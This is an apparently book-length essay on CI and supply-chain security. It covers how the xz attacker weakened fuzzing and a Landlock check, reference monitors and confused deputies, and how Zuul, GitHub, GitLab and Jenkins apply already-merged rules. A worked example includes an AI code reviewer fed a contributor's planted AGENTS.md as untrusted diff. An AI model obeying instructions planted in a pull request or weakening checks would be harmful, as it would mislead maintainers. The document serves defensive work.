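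Bachmeyer (2024), in *Update on the distro-backdoor-scanner effort*, suspects that ifunc served as a hidden flag. If so, a build without ifunc would not receive the backdoor, and the known incompatibility would have given the attacker a legitimate-looking way to keep the backdoor out of Google's tests. Bachmeyer also doubts that the backdoor needed ifunc, because another way of running code early might have worked as well.

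Freund's description of the backdoor suggests that fuzzing would probably have missed it even with ifunc on. OSS-Fuzz normally takes a project's code from its repository, but part of the backdoor was only in the release archives. The malicious build script also stopped unless it was running as part of a Debian or RPM package build with GCC, and OSS-Fuzz normally compiles with Clang. Once installed, the backdoor checked whether it was running in the SSH server program and did little in any other.

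A memory checker could detect the backdoor. One such checker, Valgrind, began reporting errors in Red Hat's distributions on March 4, 2024, and Jia Tan quickly issued a false explanation and a revised backdoor. An attacker would therefore have had good reason to keep the backdoor away from address sanitizer, another memory checker. In July 2023 the attacker may not yet have decided how the backdoor would select its targets, so turning off ifunc could have been a precaution that proved unnecessary.

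The change may also have protected ifunc itself. If the fuzzing builds had kept crashing, Collin might have removed ifunc, since it improved speed only slightly. This is also speculation, but it doesn't assume that the fuzzers could have found the backdoor.

### A full stop that disabled a sandbox

Jia Tan made another small configuration change shortly before the backdoor's discovery, and its technical effect is clear. The xz command can use Landlock, a Linux feature that lets a program give up access it doesn't need, so that a malicious archive can do less damage. CMake, one of xz's two build systems, checked for Landlock by trying to compile a short test program. The change put a stray full stop at the start of a line in that program, so it could never compile and CMake always treated Landlock as missing.

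In *CMake*, Collin (2024) removed the full stop on March 30, one day after Freund's disclosure, and described the check as sabotaged. Velvindron (2024), replying in Freund's thread, traced the line to Jia Tan's February 26 commit. Collin confirms the sabotage in a commit-by-commit review on the website of Tukaani, the project that publishes xz.

The failure was silent because the sandbox was optional. The build instructions for XZ Utils, the package that contains xz, describe the same choice in the other build system. By default, the build uses a sandbox if it finds one and otherwise continues without one. If the person building xz asks for Landlock by name, the build stops with an error when Landlock is missing. Distributions that required Landlock would have discovered the problem the first time they tried to build xz.

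Cox can't say what the change was for. It probably affected few users, because it appeared only in version 5.6.1 and distributions generally used the other build system, where the check still worked. It also didn't help the SSH backdoor, because the sandbox belongs to the xz command and not to the library that the SSH server loaded.

Git lists Collin as the committer of the sabotaged check. Cox thinks Collin probably overlooked the full stop, and Collin's own review found no sign of forged commits. If both are right, an experienced maintainer handled the change and missed the full stop.

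Some preparatory edits contained no mistakes. Jia Tan added a build script's name to `.gitignore`, the list of files that Git leaves out of the repository. Lins and colleagues call this an essential step, because the altered script then appeared only in the release archives. Collin still considers the edit correct, since the build tools generate the script and it doesn't belong in the repository.

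### When the weakened rules are the accepted rules

A two-step change can get past a sound review at the online shop. Suppose that in July, Mira opens a pull request to exclude a new directory, `exports/`, from the shop's scanner because the directory will hold generated files. The pull request adds no code, so the scanner, using the accepted configuration *c*, correctly finds nothing. A maintainer merges the exclusion, which changes the configuration on the base branch to *c′*.

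In November, Mira adds her flawed export function to that directory in a pull request that doesn't touch any settings. The scanner again reads its configuration from the base branch, as it should, and computes *R*(*c′*, change).

| Pull request | Configuration in force | Findings | Findings under *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| July: exclude `exports/` | *c* | 0 | 0 |
| November: add the flawed function | *c′* | 0 | 1 |

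Base-branch configuration works as designed in both rows, but the maintainer who accepted the exclusion in July could not have known what the directory would contain in November.

The xz case follows the same sequence, with two differences. OSS-Fuzz tests code that a project has already merged, so its result doesn't decide whether a pull request goes in. It is also unknown whether the original fuzzing settings would have caught the backdoor. The case is therefore good evidence that an attacker can get a checker's settings changed months in advance, but weaker evidence that doing so stops the checker from finding harmful code.

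### Comparing configuration over time

A project could run its checks under an older configuration as well as the current one. In the shop's case, a November scan under July's original rules would report the flaw. But every legitimate exclusion made since July would also produce findings, and maintainers would soon learn to ignore them. Reporting only the cases where one person wrote both the exclusion and the code it covers would reduce the noise. That filter would have missed the ifunc patches, because they arrived under Hans Jansen's name and Jia Tan turned off the test.

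Another approach is to track how much of the program the checker reaches. Fuzz Introspector (2026), a tool that analyses fuzzing coverage, publishes dated reports for OSS-Fuzz projects, including xz. They list the functions in the fuzzed programs and show which ones the fuzzers reached. If a build setting removes a function from those programs, the function disappears from the list instead of showing up as untested. To notice the loss, someone would have to compare the report with an older one or with the version that users install. An older report would have helped little with xz, which had used ifunc for only about two weeks when Jia Tan turned it off for fuzzing.

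After the disclosure, Hank Leininger and others searched Linux distributions for signs of the same attack. Every match outside xz was a false alarm. In April 2024 they also had a rough plan to count the packages that used ifunc and find out which had added it recently. Bachmeyer, who replied to the plan, thought that searching for text from the xz backdoor was very unlikely to find another backdoor.

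Przymus and Durieux propose watching how each contributor's expertise and activity change over time. They acknowledge that Jia Tan often behaved just as a keen, skilled volunteer would. Their study covers one attack and doesn't test a detector, so it can't show how many honest contributors such monitoring would flag.

Collin's own review is the strongest evidence that reviewing old changes can work. He identified the sabotaged Landlock check and the backdoor commits, but by then he knew whose work to distrust. Even this unusually detailed review did not cover the `.github` directory or any CI workflows in it, although setting up CI was among the jobs Jia Tan had taken on. A project looking for weakened checks should start with those files.

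### Reasons and expiry dates

Jia Tan gave a technically sound reason for the OSS-Fuzz change, so requiring a reason for every exclusion would not have stopped it. But a stated reason helps a reviewer see whether an exclusion is too broad. For example, a conflict with address sanitizer justifies turning ifunc off only in the builds that use address sanitizer.

An expiry date on the changed setting would make somebody check whether the reason for it still applied. Technical reasons like this one can lapse. Kiss's *Disable sanitizer's on ifunc resolvers* fixed the crashes in LLVM, the compiler project that includes Clang, by leaving the sanitizer's checks out of the resolvers. In xz the reason no longer exists, because Collin removed ifunc after the attack.

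If the exclusion had expired after six months, it would have come up for renewal in January 2024, several weeks before Jia Tan merged the backdoor. But OSS-Fuzz would probably have asked xz's primary contact, Jia Tan, whether to renew it, so someone other than the requester has to decide on renewal. No published study seems to have measured whether expiry dates catch hostile changes, so the case for them rests on examples like this one.

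### Reviewers outside the project

Google, an outside organisation, approved the OSS-Fuzz change after checking that Jia Tan was entitled to speak for xz. It left the project's developers to decide what to test. This policy is sensible for a service that covers many projects, but it made Google's approval almost worthless against a hostile maintainer.

Maintainers can also miss a weakness in code they know well. In November 2021, Jia Tan persuaded the maintainers of libarchive, a separate project, to replace a printing function with a less safe one. They merged the change without noticing anything suspicious. Lins and colleagues don't know whether the change was related to the xz attack.

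They discuss requiring a second person's approval and sharing audits through a tool like Cargo Vet, which checks a project's dependencies against audits by people the project trusts. They describe their assessment of these measures as preliminary. xz already had two maintainers, and the Landlock change went unnoticed in both the review and the release.

An outside reviewer would be more useful if asked a specific question, such as whether users will run any code that the test no longer covers. For the OSS-Fuzz change, the answer was yes, whether or not Jia Tan was honest. The reviewer could then have accepted the exclusion for address sanitizer and asked for another test of the ifunc code. Freund, the outsider who found the backdoor, had reviewed neither change. He measured how the installed program behaved, which no edit to a checker's settings could alter.

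## Systems that judge a change by the rules already in force

When a review uses only rules that have already been merged, anyone who wants weaker rules has to get them merged first. An attack then takes two pull requests instead of one, which gives maintainers a second chance to notice it. Several CI systems and code hosts enforce this requirement for at least some of their configuration files. Two older security concepts, the reference monitor and the confused deputy, explain why the requirement is necessary and why trusted rules alone don't protect a project's credentials.

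### The reference monitor

In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) set out an expert panel's plan for making this safe. The panel worried most about a legitimate user whose program alters the operating system to switch off its controls. It proposed building systems around a reference monitor. Whenever a program tries to use data, a device or another program, the monitor checks the attempt against a list of what the program's user may do.

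Anderson requires that the mechanism be tamper-proof, that the system invoke it for every access, and that it be small enough to analyse and test completely. GCOS III, a Honeywell operating system of the time, didn't meet these requirements. The hardware normally kept each program inside its own area of memory, but it suspended this check while the operating system worked on the program's behalf. That made the operating system part of the mechanism, and with 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was far too large to test completely.

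A reviewer that reads its rules from a pull request's head branch isn't tamper-proof, because the pull request's author can edit those rules. If the author adds an exclusion, the reviewer also no longer checks all the files. When the reviewer reads its rules from the base branch instead, the author's edits to them can't affect the review of that same pull request.

The size requirement is harder to meet. A linter's output depends on its settings, its plugins, and the workflow and scripts that start it, so all of these belong to the monitor. An AI reviewer is even further from meeting the requirement, since nobody can test how a language model will respond to every possible pull request. Protecting its instructions makes the reviewer harder to mislead, but by Anderson's standard the reviewer still shouldn't be the only barrier to a merge.

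### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users of its compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics about its own use, so the operators had given it permission to write files in its home directory, which contained the company's billing records. A user named the billing file for the debugging output, and because the compiler had permission to write there, it overwrote the records.

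According to Hardy, the compiler's code for writing output was correct when it was written, and became wrong when the operators gave the compiler more authority. The shop's test workflow went wrong in the same way, because `make test` endangered no credentials until a maintainer changed the trigger to supply the registry password. The compiler had authority from both the user and the operators and no way to keep the two apart, as is also true of a workflow that runs a stranger's files with the project's secrets.

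Hardy also explains that the compiler couldn't simply refuse the name of the billing file, because other files in the directory were sensitive too and someone would have had to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. Qodo later had the same problem with its list of banned settings. Hardy's solution was to replace file names with capabilities, which both identify a resource and grant permission to use it. The user would pass the compiler a capability for the output file, and could pass only capabilities they already had.

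CI systems mostly don't work like this, but a project can get some of the benefit by giving each job only the credentials it needs. This matters even when every rule comes from the base branch, because a job with trusted rules may still have to run a stranger's code.

### Zuul's two kinds of project

Zuul is a CI system built for OpenStack, a large open-source cloud platform. OpenDev's *Zuul* calls it a project gating system, meaning that it controls which changes can merge. Each change passes through pipelines, each a group of jobs for one stage of review. The `check` pipeline tests a newly uploaded change, and the `gate` pipeline tests it again before it merges.

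Administrators assign every repository to one of two categories. A config-project mainly holds Zuul's own settings and jobs, which run with elevated privileges. An untrusted-project is an ordinary repository that Zuul tests or deploys. The name is no comment on its developers; Zuul treats the files with caution because it may run them before anyone has reviewed them. Zuul's *Project Configuration* and Zuul's *Secret* describe how the two differ:

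| | Config-project | Untrusted-project |
|---|---|---|
| Does Zuul test a change under the settings it proposes? | no, it only checks them for errors | yes |
| When do new settings apply to other changes? | after the merge | after the merge |
| Which branches supply settings? | one | all |
| Can jobs use the project's secrets before review? | yes, because their scripts are the accepted versions | no, by default |

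For job definitions in an ordinary repository, Zuul uses the proposed configuration and computes *R*(*c′*, change), so a developer who adds a test job can see it run before merging it. This would be dangerous if the jobs had secrets. For privileged settings, Zuul uses the configuration already in force and computes *R*(*c*, change). Most settings can stay testable before merging as long as few need privileges.

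The split between config-projects and ordinary repositories protects credentials better than it protects test results. Someone can edit a job in an ordinary repository so that it tests less, and the change may then pass. Administrators can reduce this risk by defining important jobs in a config-project and adding them to other projects' pipelines from there, where ordinary changes can't edit them.

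### Trusted and proposed steps in one job

OpenDev, which runs the development services that OpenStack uses, has a base job from which all its other jobs inherit. The job consists of playbooks, which are scripts for the automation tool Ansible. When a project's test job inherits from the base job OpenDev defines, Zuul works in this order:

1. A trusted playbook copies the prepared repositories, including the proposed change, onto the test machines.
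2. The project's own playbook runs the tests, using the proposed version.
3. Trusted playbooks clean up and copy the logs to storage.

The base job has six sets of cloud credentials for the logs. Zuul gives a secret only to the playbooks of the job definition that requested it, so the project's tests can't read these credentials, even though the tests run between two steps that can. This is close to Hardy's solution, because each part of the job holds the authority for its own work. The tests still control what is in the logs, so the last step must copy the logs without executing anything in them.

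Some jobs in ordinary projects need secrets. By default, Zuul doesn't run these jobs on unreviewed changes, but administrators can allow them in a pipeline by marking it as post-review. OpenStack has such a pipeline, which starts when someone sets a flag called Allow-Post-Review in Gerrit, its code-review tool. The flag should mean that a person has read the code before it runs with access to a secret. The pipeline doesn't record a verdict on the change, so OpenStack instructs projects to add the pipeline's jobs to the gate pipeline as well.

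Zuul used to restrict untrusted playbooks further by limiting which Ansible functions they could use on Zuul's own servers. *Add docs about additional security considerations* (Blair, 2022) says the developers stopped doing this because it was laborious, error-prone and increasingly incompatible with new versions of Ansible. Trusted and untrusted playbooks can now both run any code on those servers, inside a sandbox, bubblewrap, that restricts their access to files. Anyone who escapes the sandbox may reach other jobs' secrets, so Zuul's *Unrestricted Ansible* advises operators to keep the servers up to date, and to rebuild them and replace credentials after a suspected attack. Like Amiet's advice to CodeRabbit, the new design is based on the assumption that hostile code will run.

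A system that ignores proposed rules must also ignore those that arrive through a dependency. In Zuul, a change can declare that it depends on an unmerged change in another repository, and Zuul then tests them together. Zuul's commit history describes how such a dependency could bypass the setting that limits which projects may use a job. With one type of post-review pipeline, this might have exposed a secret. If a job defined in an ordinary repository uses secrets, Zuul now automatically restricts the job to that repository.

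### Code owners and required workflows on GitHub

When a pull request changes a path that `CODEOWNERS` assigns to a person or team, GitHub asks those owners to review it. According to *About code owners* in GitHub's documentation, GitHub reads `CODEOWNERS` from the base branch, so a contributor can't take ownership of the workflows in the same pull request that edits them. The owners' approval is mandatory only if an administrator turns on a separate rule.

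Several mistakes can leave a path without the intended owner:

- GitHub skips any line with invalid syntax, and doesn't load the file at all if it is over the 3 MB limit.
- If a line names someone who has no write access, GitHub assigns no owner.
- The last matching line applies. A general line for `orders/` at the end of the file would override an earlier one for `AGENTS.md`, so the owner of `orders/` could approve a new `orders/AGENTS.md`.

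The owners file needs an owner too, or any member could approve its removal. GitHub looks for the file in `.github/`, then in the top directory, then in `docs/`, and uses the first one it finds. If the shop kept its file in the top directory and protected only that path, a pull request could add a second file in `.github/`, which GitHub would use instead of the original after the merge. GitHub recommends keeping the file in `.github/` and assigning an owner to the file or the whole directory. Assigning one to the directory is better here because it also covers the workflows.

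Organisations can keep their rules for merging in GitHub's settings, where no pull request can edit them. GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets* describes a rule that requires approval from up to 15 teams, each with its own list of paths. The same page covers required workflows, which an organisation stores in one repository and enforces in others. GitHub ignores path and branch filters in a required workflow, so an author can't avoid it by changing only certain files.

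An administrator can also pin a required workflow to a particular branch, tag or commit, as GitHub's *Requiring workflows with repository rules is generally available* (2023) announced for Enterprise Cloud customers. The scripts and settings the workflow loads need the same protection.

### GitLab's pipeline execution policies

GitLab offers a similar feature, pipeline execution policies, on its most expensive plan, Ultimate. A policy's jobs are kept in a separate project, and GitLab either adds them to each project's own pipeline or replaces that pipeline with them. When GitLab adds them, it isolates their configuration from the project's `.gitlab-ci.yml`. GitLab says that projects could otherwise manipulate the rules meant to govern them.

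According to GitLab's *Pipeline execution policies*, a policy can put its jobs in a reserved stage that runs before everything else. If that stage fails, GitLab skips all later jobs. Until version 18.10, jobs with certain settings could run anyway. GitLab also ignores commit messages that ask it to skip CI, unless the policy allows them.

Variables are a weaker point because they can change what a job does without a change to its definition. GitLab recommends blocking users' variables by default and listing the exceptions. One of its examples makes an exception for `SAST_EXCLUDED_ANALYZERS`, a variable that switches off chosen code scanners. A merge request can't set it by editing `.gitlab-ci.yml`, but someone who controls the project's CI settings can, so copying the example would let that person weaken the scan.

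GitLab also provides a sample check that fails if a merge request changes the `Makefile` or `.gitlab-ci.yml`. The check compares these files with the target branch every time, because GitLab's usual test for changed files can miss an edit after someone rewrites a commit. As written, the check would also block legitimate edits, so maintainers would need another way to approve them.

### Jenkins: the old pipeline file and the new scripts

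Jenkins, a CI server, reads the steps it runs from a `Jenkinsfile` in the repository. This file can contain the settings that isolate pull requests from the rest of the system. Jenkins' *Support a trusted list of fork authors in GitHub Branch Source Plugin* quotes documentation explaining that a trust policy exists because a hostile pull request could otherwise remove its own restrictions.

When a pull request comes from an untrusted author, Jenkins uses the base branch's `Jenkinsfile`. CloudBees, which sells Jenkins products, has a support article, *Why Jenkinsfile changes Are Not Reflected in PR Build*, for people who have edited the file and can't see why nothing changed. The reason is in the build log, but someone who looks only at the result could easily think the new steps had passed.

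Jenkins still builds the rest of the pull request. In Jenkins' *Misleading documentation for permissions*, a user complains that the documentation seemed to promise Jenkins wouldn't do this, and points out that an attacker can change any file the trusted `Jenkinsfile` calls. This is indirect poisoned pipeline execution again. A proposal in the Jenkins issue tracker would openly stop such builds instead of continuing with the trusted `Jenkinsfile`, and let a maintainer start them manually. This would be clearer for the pull request's author, but every outside contribution would have to wait for a maintainer.

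Jenkins must also identify trusted authors correctly. Red Hat's *CVE-2024-28152* describes a flaw in the Jenkins plugin for Bitbucket, another code host. With Bitbucket Server, the default policy accepted `Jenkinsfile` changes from people without write access, so the protection didn't cover some of the authors it was meant to restrict. A later version fixed this.

### Merge bots

Merge bots such as Mergify and Palantir's policy-bot apply a project's written rules about which pull requests can merge, for example that two members must have approved. Some also perform the merge. If one of those bots read its rules from the pull request's head, an author could add a rule that permits their own pull request, and the bot would merge it with the project's authority, much as Hardy's compiler overwrote the billing file. policy-bot avoids this by reading its policy from the target branch.

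A merge bot can report its decision as a required check, which administrators should accept only from the bot's own app.

### Limiting the damage when an accepted rule is wrong

None of these systems can determine whether an accepted rule is good, and the change to xz's fuzzing settings had a sound technical reason. A project therefore needs defences that still work if its rules are wrong.

Requiring an owner's approval is the most direct defence. The owned paths should include the scripts and setup actions that the workflows call, since the attacker changed those at awesome-go, Akri and Trivy. GitHub can also cancel an approval when the author pushes new changes, so that nobody can get a harmless version approved and then add to it. But owner approval only prevents the merge, and doesn't stop code that runs as soon as someone opens the pull request.

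Jobs that run proposed code should have no access to secrets, because building a contribution usually requires only reading the repository and reporting a result.

Two-stage workflows keep the credential away from the pull request's code when publishing a result requires write access. For example, the shop's `pull_request` workflow could save the percentage of the program that its tests cover, and a `workflow_run` workflow could then post that number as a comment.

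The saved file is untrusted, so the second workflow should accept only a number from 0 to 100 and stop otherwise. It also shouldn't take the pull request's number from that file, or a contributor could make it comment on someone else's pull request. It can instead identify the pull request from the commit that GitHub recorded for the first run. The two stages protect the token, but the contributor could still report 95% when the true figure is 40%, so the project should treat the percentage as the contributor's own claim.

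Projects can also require separate pull requests for configuration changes, with a check that fails when a pull request changes both review configuration and ordinary code. An exclusion is easier to notice on its own than among 30 changed files. Separation also lets maintainers decide on a rule before the code that depends on it comes in. This requirement wouldn't have stopped the two-step change at the shop, because Mira had already separated the exclusion from the code.

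### The shop's repository, file by file

Suppose the shop's public repository belongs to an organisation on GitHub's free plan. Ines and Tomas maintain it, and three other members have write access. They want to run a test suite, ESLint and an AI reviewer on every contribution, and set this up in five steps.

1. They create `.github/CODEOWNERS` and make themselves joint owners of `.github/`, the tests, the linter settings, the package files, and every `AGENTS.md` and `CLAUDE.md` at any depth. These lines go last so that no general line overrides them. Either owner's approval is enough, so Tomas can approve a change that Ines proposes.
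2. In GitHub's settings, they require a pull request for every change to `main`, with one approval, an owner's approval for owned files, and a pass from `tests` and `lint`. They accept those checks only from GitHub Actions. New commits cancel earlier approvals, and nobody can bypass the rules.
3. The `tests` workflow runs on `pull_request` and uses the simulated merge, because tests have to run the proposed code. It has no secrets.
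4. The `lint` workflow also runs on `pull_request`, on a separate runner. It copies `main` into the top directory, installs ESLint from there, and puts the proposed files in a subdirectory. It names the settings file from `main` explicitly and turns off comments that disable rules. The exclusions have to be written so that they still match paths in the subdirectory.
5. The AI review workflow runs on `pull_request_target` when a maintainer adds a label. It copies only `main` and gets the proposed changes as a diff. The reviewer can read files and post comments, but it has no command line. Its API key has a spending limit and is in an environment that only `main` can use. Because GitHub's default rule blocks this trigger, the maintainers allow it for this one file.

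| File | Version the job reads | Who must approve a change | Credentials in the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| `tests.yml`, test files | simulated merge | Ines or Tomas | read-only token |
| `package.json` in the `tests` job | simulated merge | Ines or Tomas | read-only token |
| `lint.yml` | simulated merge | Ines or Tomas | read-only token |
| `eslint.config.js` and `package.json` in the `lint` job | `main` | Ines or Tomas | read-only token |
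| `ai-review.yml` | `main` | Ines or Tomas | token that can comment; AI key |
| `AGENTS.md`, `CLAUDE.md` | `main` | Ines or Tomas | token that can comment; AI key |
| `.github/CODEOWNERS` | base branch | Ines or Tomas | none; GitHub reads it directly |
| other source files | simulated merge for `tests`, head for `lint`, diff for the AI reviewer | any member | those of each job above |

The table describes pull requests from forks. A member working on a branch in the shop's own repository could edit a workflow to get a token with write access, but could not get the AI key, because the environment protects it.

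Mira opens a pull request from her fork. It adds an export function with a linting error in a new file, excludes that file from linting in `eslint.config.js`, and adds an `orders/AGENTS.md` with guidance for AI tools. The tests pass. The linter uses the settings from `main` and finds the error, so the lint check fails. Once a maintainer adds the label, the AI reviewer receives her `AGENTS.md` as part of the diff but doesn't load it as instructions. GitHub also requests approval from Ines and Tomas because she changed two kinds of owned file.

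If Mira thinks the exclusion is justified, she can propose it in a separate pull request. Once an owner approves and merges it, the linter will skip her file on its next run. Otherwise she has to fix the error.

This setup has two weak points. Mira could edit `lint.yml` itself so that the job passes without checking anything. Only an owner's review can stop this, and only if the owner notices the edit. An organisation with GitHub's Enterprise Cloud plan could prevent it with a required workflow. The pull request's author also supplies the tests, so the owners have to look for deleted or weakened ones. Pull requests often touch tests, especially when agents write them, so on a busy project this rule would send much of the work to the owners, though two people can probably manage it in a repository of 400 files.

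If the shop's tests needed the registry password, step 3 wouldn't work for forks. The maintainers could run the tests that need the password after reading the code, as OpenStack does, or only after the merge.

### What trusted rules cost

The most obvious cost is that maintainers can't try a trusted rule before they merge it. OpenDev's base job is an extreme case, because a faulty version would break every other job, including the ones that have to pass before a correction can merge. The comments in the file by OpenDev therefore prescribe a special procedure:

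1. Check that a spare copy of the job, `base-test`, is identical to `base`.
2. Change `base-test` and merge the change. No job normally uses the copy, so a mistake there breaks nothing.
3. Propose a change that makes an ordinary job inherit from `base-test`, marked as not for merging, and wait for the results.
4. Copy the new version into `base`, with a link to the results for reviewers.
5. After that merges, abandon the trial change.

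One edit therefore takes at least two merges and a third change that the developers throw away. The procedure works because Zuul does test an ordinary project's choice of parent job as proposed. It guards against mistakes more than attacks. `base-test` has the same cloud credentials as `base`, so a hostile edit to the copy would be just as dangerous. Gerrit's developers use the same procedure for their own base job.

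Keeping the trusted part small reduces this problem. On a mailing list hosted by OpenDev, Paul Belanger of Red Hat wrote that people changing trusted jobs usually merge a patch and then hope the job still works. He proposed moving a step that sets up download mirrors out of the trusted job, because it used no secrets and didn't affect Zuul's security. The shop could apply the same test to its own files and let members freely edit a setting that controls only the layout of a report.

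Trial runs can help where the system supports them. GitHub's evaluate mode lets an organisation run a required workflow without blocking merges, and the shop could add an optional job that lints each pull request under its proposed settings. Neither removes the extra step, and a small project's maintainers may struggle to justify two pull requests and an owner's time for a one-line exclusion.

Old rules can also reject correct new code. Suppose a pull request at the shop starts using a new JavaScript feature and upgrades ESLint to a version that supports it. The `lint` job fails because it installs the old version from `main`, which can't parse the new code. The maintainers have to merge the upgrade first, and the new version has to work with the existing code. If it doesn't, an owner has to relax the requirement for one merge, which is the same exception an attacker would ask for.

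Central rules make this more likely because the people who write them may not know every project the rules cover. GitLab warns that a pipeline fails if a policy and a project list the same stages in different orders, for example when the policy puts build before test and the project does the reverse. An organisation can pin a required workflow to one commit to prevent unexpected changes, but somebody then has to remember to update it.

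A pull request can also pass its checks under the old rules and still be open when a stricter rule merges. GitHub's strict setting for required checks makes the author update the branch from the base branch before merging, which reruns the checks under the new rule. Every merge then requires the other open pull requests to rerun their checks, so busy projects often choose the looser setting and accept that some changes will merge after passing only the old rules.
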